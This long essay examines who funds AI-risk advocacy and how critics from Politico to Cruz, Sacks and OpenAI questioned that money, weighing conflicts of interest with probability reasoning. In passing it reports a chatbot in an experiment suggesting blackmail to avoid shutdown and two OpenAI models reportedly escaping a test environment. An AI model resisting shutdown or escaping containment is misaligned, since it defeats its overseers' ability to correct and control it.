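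Suppose people think there is a 1 percent chance that the levee is about to fail. An independent inspector would give a warning for 90 percent of failing levees and, by mistake, for 10 percent of sound ones, so her warning is nine times as likely if the levee is failing. Hearing it should raise their odds of failure from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a chance of about 8 percent.

Now suppose the donor's money makes her quicker to raise the alarm, so that she also warns about 60 percent of sound levees. Her warning is then only one and a half times as likely if the levee is failing as if it is sound, and it raises the chance of failure from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. If she would give the same warning whatever she found, the chance stays at 1 percent. Evidence of bias can make her warning worthless, but it does not make the levee any safer than people thought before she spoke.

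The same arithmetic supports the complaint that lawmakers may mistake one donor's preference for several independent judgments. If two independent inspectors give the warning, the odds rise to 81 to 99, a 45 percent chance. But if the donor hired the second inspector for already agreeing with the first, the second warning adds very little evidence.

The 2023 warnings included claims of both kinds. Anyone can look for a flaw in Krueger's argument that developers can specify an AI system's goals only approximately. Raji did this with a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding, which suggested that models like ChatGPT could speed up the development of bioweapons. She was angry about the study and objected that "all of this is stuff that you can literally Google". That objection would be just as good against a study with no outside funding, and researchers can test it by comparing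 people who have a chatbot with people who have only a search engine.

The extinction statement was one sentence followed by a list of names. It gave no argument to check, so the public had to decide how far to trust the signatories. Reporters were right to ask who they were, what they owned and who had paid the organiser. The answers give readers reason to discount some signatures, such as those of executives with products to sell, but much less reason to discount Hinton's.

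Funding is also direct evidence of which subjects get a hearing. Ted Lieu told Politico that he thought most people who warned of existential threats "believe what they're saying", but he wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition. Venkatasubramanian thought that Congress would give AI only brief attention. "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" he asked. Both men could accept that the danger was real and still think that one donor's priorities were taking up too much of lawmakers' time. It is a fallacy only to conclude that the danger isn't real because it gets too much attention.

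### Whether industry lobbying got gentler treatment

Some effective altruists complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange and possibly sinister. His articles on the industry mostly answer this complaint well. On 3 December he wrote that the AAAS fellowship was "covered with AI industry fingerprints" and asked whether programmes like it were closer to "an industry lobbying campaign" than to disinterested expertise. He quoted Stretton repeating the accusation from October. He also reported that two members of Congress had fellows "presented by" Google and Facebook through the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. Graves compared the logos attached to those fellows to NASCAR sponsorship and called the arrangement "almost certainly" unethical.

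Politico's May 2024 article on the "loosely coordinated campaign" led by IBM and Meta described a "new influence web", much like the "sprawling web of AI influence" that Bordelon had attributed to Open Philanthropy. It also reported that the companies had already caused key lawmakers to soften their language, which was more success than Bordelon had been able to prove for the Horizon fellows. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI task force, called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path".

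The complaint is more justified against Bordelon's article of 30 December, which attributed part of the effective altruists' success to "the virtual absence of meaningful opposition" and presented Meta and IBM as only beginning to resist. But Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024) reported that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had each spent more than $10 million on lobbying, though nobody knows how much of that concerned AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* later found that 17 percent of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2023. Bordelon may have meant that few of them were arguing against existential risk in particular, which is plausible because many companies were then publicly cooperative about regulation. His 3 December article also didn't mention where the fellows with corporate funding lived or whom they dated.

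Other outlets were gentler with the industry than Bordelon was. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists who spent much of their time explaining the technology, though it mentioned that they were also putting money into campaign accounts. One lobbyist, from a trade group that included Microsoft and OpenAI, said of lawmakers, "They want to be educated." Bordelon's October article treated "educating members" as one of the activities that made Horizon's fellows suspect. A media criticism article on Common Dreams complained that news outlets presented lawmakers' private dinners and meetings with AI executives as proof of dedication, and that one local station called the executives "industry experts".

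The stories about corporate funding could also become harsher when other outlets retold them. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, a Korean version of the 3 December article, reported concerns that the companies were trying to control "the regulatory discussion process itself". AAAS had told Bordelon that the companies had no say even in choosing the fellows.

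A consistent reader would treat the companies' arguments the same way as the charities'. IBM and Meta told lawmakers that strict safety rules would hand America's lead in AI to China, and both would have gained from looser rules. Their potential gain is a good reason to want figures on Chinese AI from someone else, but their argument could still be right.

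## Lawmakers, officials and companies who took up the charge

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, like IBM and Meta, feared that strict rules would help China overtake America in AI. In 2024, as the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he used the reporting on Open Philanthropy to attack President Biden's AI order and the people who had helped write it. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Anthropic and the donors behind AI safety groups. The same year, OpenAI subpoenaed its critics for the names of their funders.

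The critics in Politico's 2023 articles had mostly feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. Cruz and Sacks wanted fewer rules, but they relied on much of the same evidence.

### Cruz's letters to four agencies

Cruz began in the summer of 2024 by writing to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. He asked how agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under Biden's order after hiring only 150 people to work on AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. He suspected that outside organisations had lent the agencies staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law that lets Horizon pay fellows in federal agencies.

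He cited a 2022 Politico report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was funding jobs for his associates in the White House science office. He also cited a March 2024 report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. In a footnote to one of the letters, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he also named two officials who had worked for AI companies. Paul Christiano, at the government's AI Safety Institute, had led a team at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins, at the National Security Council, had spent five years at Google DeepMind.

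Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". But Schmidt no longer ran Google, Moskovitz gave through a philanthropy, and a company's former employees do not necessarily still serve it. AI companies did help pay for staff in the Senate, where two of Cruz's Republican colleagues, Mike Rounds and Bill Cassidy, had AAAS fellows, but Cruz wrote only to Biden's agencies.

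He had a good point about disclosure. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, so Congress cannot easily find out how many there are or who pays for them. That would be a problem even if every fellow came from a university.

### The letter to RAND

On 13 September 2024 Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny about RAND's part in drafting the order. His letter, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, has 32 footnotes. Six cite Bordelon's articles in Politico, directly or by referring back to an earlier note.

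| Footnotes | Claim in the letter | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 12 and 13 | Matheny admitted that RAND helped draft the order, a spokesperson played this down, and RAND staff supplied "substantial" drafts | Politico, December 2023; for the drafts, also an interview with RAND experts |
| 17 | Open Philanthropy is "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI | Politico, February 2024 |
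| 18 | Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks | Politico, December 2023; two Open Philanthropy grant pages |
| 19 | Open Philanthropy funds Horizon, which places AI staff in agencies and think tanks, including RAND | Politico, December 2023; Horizon's website |

Cruz's account of the drafting was more careful than some others. The Daily Beast corrected a March 2024 article that had apparently credited RAND with drafting the whole order. The corrected version says RAND "helped consult and guide" it.

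Cruz's staff also did their own research. Their $16 million figure is evidently the sum of the April and October gifts, because the footnote cites Open Philanthropy's pages for those two, and it leaves out the May biosecurity gift.

The letter also noted that Matheny, RAND's chief executive, sat on Horizon's board. Horizon paid fellows to work at RAND, which made the tie between the two organisations closer than a shared donor would have. Horizon disclosed the tie on its website.

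The claim in footnote 17 is wrong. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so the money went from the donor to the companies. Cruz's other link between RAND and OpenAI was Tasha McCauley, a part-time RAND researcher who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023 after voting to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The letter's footnote cites a Reuters report on former board members who warned against letting AI companies govern themselves, so she is a poor example of someone promoting OpenAI's interests.

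### How Cruz added censorship

Cruz opened the letter by accusing the Biden administration of a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" on social media. He took the phrase from a dissent in a Supreme Court case that the challengers had lost because they had no standing to sue. He argued that the people and organisations shaping AI rules were "the very same ones" who had helped to censor Americans online.

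His evidence was a separate set of RAND projects. The Department of Homeland Security had given RAND contracts in 2021 and 2022 to research misinformation. A 2023 RAND paper discussed tracking false information in the metaverse, a name for shared virtual worlds. In April 2024, two other RAND researchers, Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, suggested that the government could set basic requirements for content moderation by AI platforms.

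The letter names nobody who worked on both misinformation and the order. Taxpayers funded the Homeland Security research, and Open Philanthropy had no part in it. Both subjects involved RAND, a large organisation with many projects. The order's reporting rule did not cover a model's political opinions. Cruz could reasonably object to federal work on misinformation, but Moskovitz's money was irrelevant to that objection.

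RAND had until 27 September to answer. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five demands:

- A detailed explanation of RAND's role in drafting the order.
- The names of RAND staff who had worked with or for the federal government.
- Every federal grant or contract since January 2021 that related to AI or misinformation.
- A list of all meetings with federal employees from June to the start of November 2023.
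- All documents and research that RAND had given the government since January 2021.

The fifth demand would have covered most of what RAND does. The list of meetings could have helped show whether the White House asked RAND for help or RAND arrived with rules it already wanted, a question Bordelon had left open. RAND does not appear to have replied publicly, and Cruz, as a member of the minority party, could not force it to. He became the committee's chairman in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked the order.

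In a December 2023 letter about research grants, the House Science Committee cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as an example of work that failed scientific peer review. A RAND spokeswoman, Erin Dick, replied that the committee had misrepresented the report and that it had gone through peer review, as all RAND reports do. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a repost of Politico's story, includes her reply. She was describing RAND's own review process, so both sides could be right if the committee meant review by a scientific journal.

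### Attacks on the critics' own concerns

In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, for failing to register as a foreign agent. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he said that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, commented on federal proposals and spoken at a Senate forum. The centre was also holding an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

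The Foreign Agents Registration Act can cover political work for a foreign charity as well as for a foreign government. So there may have been grounds to ask whether the centre should have registered, even if no government had given it orders. But Cruz also warned against "allowing foreign nations to dictate" American AI policy, and a conference is weak evidence that any nation was doing so.

Cruz complained that the centre counted "unemployment" and "inequality" among the risks of AI, which he took as a sign of left-wing social policy. A year earlier, Deborah Raji and other critics had complained that the safety network neglected such harms. In his letters to the agencies, Cruz also called "algorithmic discrimination" an "alarmist phrase" meant to justify policing AI. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Venkatasubramanian had helped to write, includes protection from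 such discrimination as one of its five principles.

Cruz had therefore adopted the critics' complaint about the network while attacking the work they wanted to protect. He could do so because a record of grants doesn't show what the government should regulate. People who want action on biased hiring software can cite the $16 million, and so can people who want no AI rules at all.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

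On 14 October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had opposed licensing in 2023. Sacks said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

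Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic preferred one federal standard but had supported SB 53, a California law, because Congress was moving too slowly. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. According to Amodei, it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so it had to comply.

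As Amodei describes it, SB 53 deals well with the concern about start-ups. The difficult case for licensing was a well-funded start-up that wanted to train a large model but had little to sell yet. SB 53 would exempt such a company because its threshold is based on revenue rather than model size. Amodei also wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, which gave Anthropic a reason not to harm them.

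His answer is weaker against a narrower version of the charge. Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so the law required little new work from it, while a large rival without one would have to write one. This gave Anthropic a small advantage, which the rival could remove by publishing its own policy. A law can also help a company and the public at the same time.

Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's responsibility for state laws. Earlier in 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but so had many other organisations, and nearly every Republican senator voted to remove it. As a venture capitalist, Sacks had his own financial interest, because firms like his make money when start-ups grow quickly.

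In November he moved from criticizing one company to criticizing the whole network, blaming the American public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of groups and her total of more than $1 billion. She wrote that the "inflated ecosystem" was "not a grassroots movement. It's a top down one", and named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor.

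Her map is evidence of common funding. It includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, but Sacks called the billion dollars "propaganda money" and claimed it had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. The Campaign for AI Safety had tested that word on the public in 2023, when it had about $2,000 in its account.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In China, 83 percent of people thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their media, politics and experience of economic growth. He would have needed to compare the United States with similar countries where these donors spend little, or to show that Americans became more worried as the spending rose.

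Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Later research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, supports him, finding that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI. If the billion dollars was meant to make Americans fear extinction above all, it largely failed.

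Open Philanthropy answered that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders of both parties agreed. It described the work it funded as "thoughtful" and "nonpartisan". This responded to the word "doomer", but Open Philanthropy did not say how much of its money had gone to persuading the public, which would have tested Sacks' claim.

In July 2026, critics again accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had performed almost as well as the best American models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had then signed a letter against restricting such models. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied to the critics that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*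 (2026). The letter's signatories also had commercial interests, and they had coordinated as openly as the signatories of the 2023 warnings.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used the courts to ask who was funding its critics. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival, had sued to stop the company from changing into a more conventional business. OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that also opposed the change, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

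OpenAI alleged coordination only as a suspicion. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company wanted to know whether Encode, a three-person policy group, was working "in collaboration with third parties who have a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He also said that Encode's funding was not "fully disclosed", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said that advocacy groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

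*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) gave the fullest account of what the company wanted. Futurism described the questions in the subpoena to Encode about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

| Recipient | What OpenAI asked for | What the recipient answered |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Musk's part in founding it; exchanges with Musk or Zuckerberg; documents on SB 53 | No such exchanges took place |
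| The Midas Project | Every donor, with dates and amounts; everything on OpenAI's governance | Its income the year before was below $75,000 |
| San Francisco Foundation | Links to Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta; everything on OpenAI's structure | It had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no ties to Musk |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents on two other California bills | None reported |
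| Future of Life Institute | A "quite broad" set of documents | It remained focused on its mission |

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and Ekō, a campaign group, also received subpoenas.

Kwon suspected Encode mainly because it had filed a brief in support of Musk's case. He later gave a similar reason for the other subpoenas. But *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that people who fear advanced AI had their own reason to oppose the restructuring. They believed it would weaken the nonprofit that was supposed to control the company.

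The commentary also guessed at motives, calling the conspiracy accusation "presumably mostly or entirely an op" without evidence that anyone at OpenAI disbelieved the accusation. OpenAI had more reason to ask the Future of Life Institute about Musk than to ask the others, because he had been one of the institute's major donors.

It is reasonable to ask an advocacy group who funds it, and Bordelon had asked Horizon much the same question. But Horizon could decline to answer him, while a subpoena has legal force, and the documents would have gone to OpenAI, the company the groups were criticising. Some contained confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI also wanted the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

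The questions about California bills had little to do with Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, asked what OpenAI could gain from learning whom he had spoken to about SB 53. Kwon answered that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only sent comments on "harmonization with other standards". Field, however, reported that the company had fought it publicly.

The subpoenas took up their recipients' time and money. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly, at what he called a possible risk to his career, that "this doesn't seem great". In August 2025 a judge said the court was reconsidering an earlier decision to allow some of OpenAI's requests, after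 seeing how much the company was trying to obtain.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any document showing that Musk or Zuckerberg paid for or directed these groups' criticism. It had won the trial against Musk by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that victory neither confirmed nor dispelled the suspicions about the nonprofits.

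By then the accusers disagreed about whom the network was supposed to serve. Cruz thought it served OpenAI and Anthropic, Sacks thought it served Anthropic, and OpenAI suspected Musk or Zuckerberg was behind it. Different groups in the network might have had different patrons, but Encode could hardly have been working for OpenAI while trying to stop the company's restructuring.

### Payments to content creators

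The reporting on paid creators in April 2026 gave opponents firmer evidence, because it included terms and prices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* carried a Washington Post story on several programmes:

- The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks and required them to spend 60 percent of their content on AI's impact on society.
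- The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since 2025, and its application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month.
- ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid for collaborations with YouTube channels. Its founder is Andrea Miotti, the critic of company influence in Clarke's article on Sunak's advisers.

Paid collaborations gave ControlAI a much larger audience than its own channel did. The channel's videos had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel hosted by Hank Green, which had 1.8 million views.

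The 60 percent rule clearly shows a programme deciding what its fellows talk about, though it set only the subject and left the conclusions open. Videos about automation at work counted towards it. Nobody had documented a programme doing this with the Horizon fellows. Green took ControlAI's money and still said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He had also done unsponsored interviews with critics of the AI companies' hype.

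The story does not establish whether each creator named the sponsor in the video itself, so it does not settle whether any of this was astroturfing. It also does not show that payment was the main cause of exaggeration, since the chance to attract more YouTube viewers could be reason enough. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI channel, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views.

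By April, political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump were calling the safety groups "doomers" who promoted rules that would favour Anthropic. Sacks, who had left the White House, had started his own political committee. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed "doomers" for a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house. An online account in the suspect's name had discussed a book that predicts human extinction from AI. That is a reason to ask how campaigners talk about the danger, but it is irrelevant to who funds them. The Washington Post disclosed in its story that it had a content partnership with OpenAI.

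Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that safety advocates were raising the alarm to help AI companies. He saw a "real risk" that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, still made the argument of 2023, saying that money on both sides had polarised the field just as AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

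### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and mentions no accusation that a donor or a company arranged the letter. A slower pace could protect the leading companies from competitors, but it would also delay their own products, and they had spent heavily to move fast.

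Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw his post as either a public relations blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

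Axios did not name anyone who had called the post marketing, and its only evidence was the timing. The charge was about Hubinger's post, not Coxon's resignation. A company would have little reason to tell investors that it cannot control what it plans to build, even if it might want them to think its products are immensely powerful. Hubinger may have meant what he wrote, and Axios noted that prominent AI researchers had said similar things for years.

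The reaction was so large that people could easily suspect a campaign. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. If donors were responsible for Coxon's audience, it is unclear why they did so little for Sharma, who left the same company seven months earlier.

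Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had changed. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and 77 percent of respondents in a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about higher electricity bills. He also described an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. Even if nobody plans it, a cascade can also make agreement look wider than it is.

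In his letters, Cruz had cited Christiano's old job at OpenAI as a sign of industry influence. That week, Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that building superintelligence without better safeguards would mean permanently losing control of it, and that "most people could die". Cruz had accused the Biden administration in 2024 of wanting to protect the public from "undefined 'harms'". Within about two days of Coxon's post, he called the risk "scary as hell".

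## How the organisations answered and what they changed

The organisations Cruz had attacked had already spent three years answering questions about their money by the time he called the danger "scary as hell". They mostly answered with statements to reporters, but a few people and organisations also gave up a position, moved money or changed how they presented themselves.

| Response | Dated example |
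|---|---|
| Denying control | October 2023: RAND's spokesman says "strict guidelines" stop funders from influencing its analysis |
| Defending the substance | February 2024: a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm says the risks of AI "remain neglected" |
| Disclosing more | November 2025: Open Philanthropy's new website names other donors, if they agree |
| Creating distance | December 2023: Jason Matheny of RAND leaves the trust that helps oversee Anthropic |
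| Avoiding the effective altruist label | November 2025: Open Philanthropy announces its new name without mentioning effective altruism |
| Accusing critics of having funders | December 2023: Samuel Hammond calls some critics "astroturfed activists" |

Outsiders can rarely check a denial of control, because they don't hear what funders and grantees say to each other. Accusing the critics is a worse answer, since it repeats the reasoning the organisations had complained about. Matthew Adelstein, the student who disputed Sacks' claims, told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing with a warning "isn't an argument against it". The same reasoning applies to the campaigns about diversity that, by Hammond's account, wealthy people had paid for.

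### Matheny's resignation from Anthropic's trust

Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in the same month that Politico reported RAND's part in Biden's AI order. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's explanation that he wanted to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. The explanation does not mention Politico, and it is unclear if he resigned before or after the article appeared.

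He was right to resign, but he did so late, because RAND staff had helped draft the order while he was a trustee. RAND had defended him as "financially disinterested", and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. By resigning anyway, he in effect accepted that a trustee can have a conflict of interest without owning shares.

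Paul Christiano left Anthropic's trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He was apparently one of the trust's five original trustees. If so, he had a role at Anthropic while he sat on the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce.

### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the whole stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The Washington Examiner wrote that he did this to avoid the appearance of conflicts of interest. Coacci (2025) gave a different purpose in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, writing that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle "to reinvest its returns". Both could be true, but neither article quotes Moskovitz on his reasons.

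The transfer is a good answer to the charge that he wanted to get rich from AI rules. It does less to resolve the wider conflict of interest, because the charity now has the financial stake he gave up. If the shares doubled in value, the charity would have another $500 million to give away, nearly as much as the couple donated over most of 2025. Its staff would therefore have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even though none of them would earn more.

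Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce, dealt with the same problem more thoroughly by selling his Anthropic shares at a fixed past value. Moskovitz's charity could also sell its shares and invest the money in something unrelated to AI. It is unclear whether the charity has done so.

The transfer also had no effect on Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, who has declared a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. His declaration is more useful than Open Philanthropy's 2023 denial that anyone involved was after money, because readers can see what the interest is and decide how much it matters.

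### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Berger, its chief executive, wrote that working with more donors was "a key reason" for the change (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The organisation had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2024, and over twice as much by that point in 2025. It had a team of ten for such partnerships. If the couple gave about $600 million in 2025, other donors supplied roughly a quarter of the total.

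Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gave further reasons for the change. Outsiders treated Open Philanthropy and the couple's foundation as the same thing, and often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. A staff member told effective altruists online that some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI, and that some grant seekers had mistaken it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The similarity to OpenAI's name was a handicap because critics said Open Philanthropy served AI companies.

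Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, a report for Semafor, wrote that Politico's stories had "bothered" Open Philanthropy, and that in recent months it had hired experienced political communications staff and renamed itself. He did not say the stories had caused the renaming, and the organisation does not mention them in its own account of the change.

Open Philanthropy's first director of communications arrived in the summer of 2024, a few months after the last of Politico's main reports, and began to review how the organisation presented itself. In February 2025 its leaders debated whether to keep the name and improve only the website. They decided to look for alternatives, but would have kept "Open Philanthropy" if they had found nothing better. Bad press may have been one reason for creating the communications post, but ordinary growth may have been another,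 and the new donors are enough to explain the new name.

Neither announcement contains the words "effective altruism". On the same day, the staff member who answered questions from effective altruists assured them that the organisation's relationship with the movement would not change and that it would keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. The announcements don't contradict this assurance, and it was natural for effective altruists to be the ones asking. But a donor who read only the announcements would not have learned that the organisation was still one of the movement's main funders. Berger was more open with a general audience in September 2026, when he told Smith about this funding and added that many of his staff came from outside the movement.

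### What the new website discloses

Open Philanthropy changed its website along with its name. It had listed its grants in one central database, and critics such as Weiss-Blatt and Cruz's staff had used such records extensively. On the new site, each area of work is a separate fund with its own page, which shows a selection of "featured" grants and lists donors who agree to be named.

Naming the donors is an improvement, because the old organisation had few outside donors to name. The condition attached to it is a weakness, because a Senate office that wants to know who paid for advice on AI cares most about the donors who would rather not be named. A selection of grants is also a poor substitute for a full list, because someone adding up everything the organisation has given to Horizon would need the small, routine grants as well as the ones it chooses to highlight.

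Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it had become less open in some ways. It recalled that it once published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, and even wrote about the possible drawbacks of people it had hired, but said that this "radical transparency" had not scaled well. The change began years before Politico took an interest, when the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, decided to use the word "transparency" less because it suggested that everything would be published. Press attention therefore did not cause the change, but the organisation simplified its records at a time when lawmakers of both parties had started to ask where the money went.

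### What effective altruists said to each other

Members of effective altruism's main web forum discussed Politico's article on the Horizon fellows soon after it appeared in October 2023, and several thought it unfair. One complained that Bordelon held criticism of effective altruism to a lower standard than defences of it. Another said that effective altruists had written at great length on the questions Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked in the article, and that a few minutes of searching would have found the answers.

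That is a fair criticism of the article. A third complaint was that Bordelon dismissed the funder's argument about licences without giving reasons. This was only partly right, because Deborah Raji explained in the same article why licences might protect the largest companies.

Others on the forum thought their colleagues should complain less. One wrote that the posts on AI risk were full of jargon and written for people who already accepted the premises, so a journalist could hardly be expected to get much from them. The same person added that effective altruists carefully measured the results of malaria charities but had nothing similar for their AI safety spending, and that anyone who raised this usually got downvoted. If so, the forum had a mild version of the problem Bordelon's anonymous sources described, in which people who doubt the danger find it easier to say nothing.

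The ties to AI companies divided the forum more sharply. One member disliked the mocking tone of much of the criticism but thought it entirely reasonable to raise the investments, the board seat and the marriage. He guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would look no worse than other attempts by companies and foundations to advise Congress, and he asked for evidence either way. Bordelon's December article on the fellows paid by Google and Microsoft provided some of that evidence.

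Another member passed on a more serious claim from Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She had written that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigning for a pause because they could lose influence with the companies. If she is right, the ties would make the warnings the public hears quieter, the opposite of what most critics feared. A list of rejected applications, with the reasons, would be good evidence for or against her claim.

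### Donors who work at Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's employees may now fund the organisations he has funded. According to one estimate quoted on the forum, people sympathetic to effective altruism held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. A commenter warned in reply that these holdings could lead the movement to criticise Anthropic too gently, attack OpenAI too hard and skew its policy proposals in Anthropic's favour.

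*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another post on the forum, describes how this could happen without anyone giving instructions. "Moloch" is slang among effective altruists for a bad outcome that nobody wants but everyone's incentives produce. Anthropic's employees share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so their separate donations may favour the same kinds of group. According to the post, they also disagree, and some may even fund work close to the campaign for a pause, but the effect only requires enough of them to agree.

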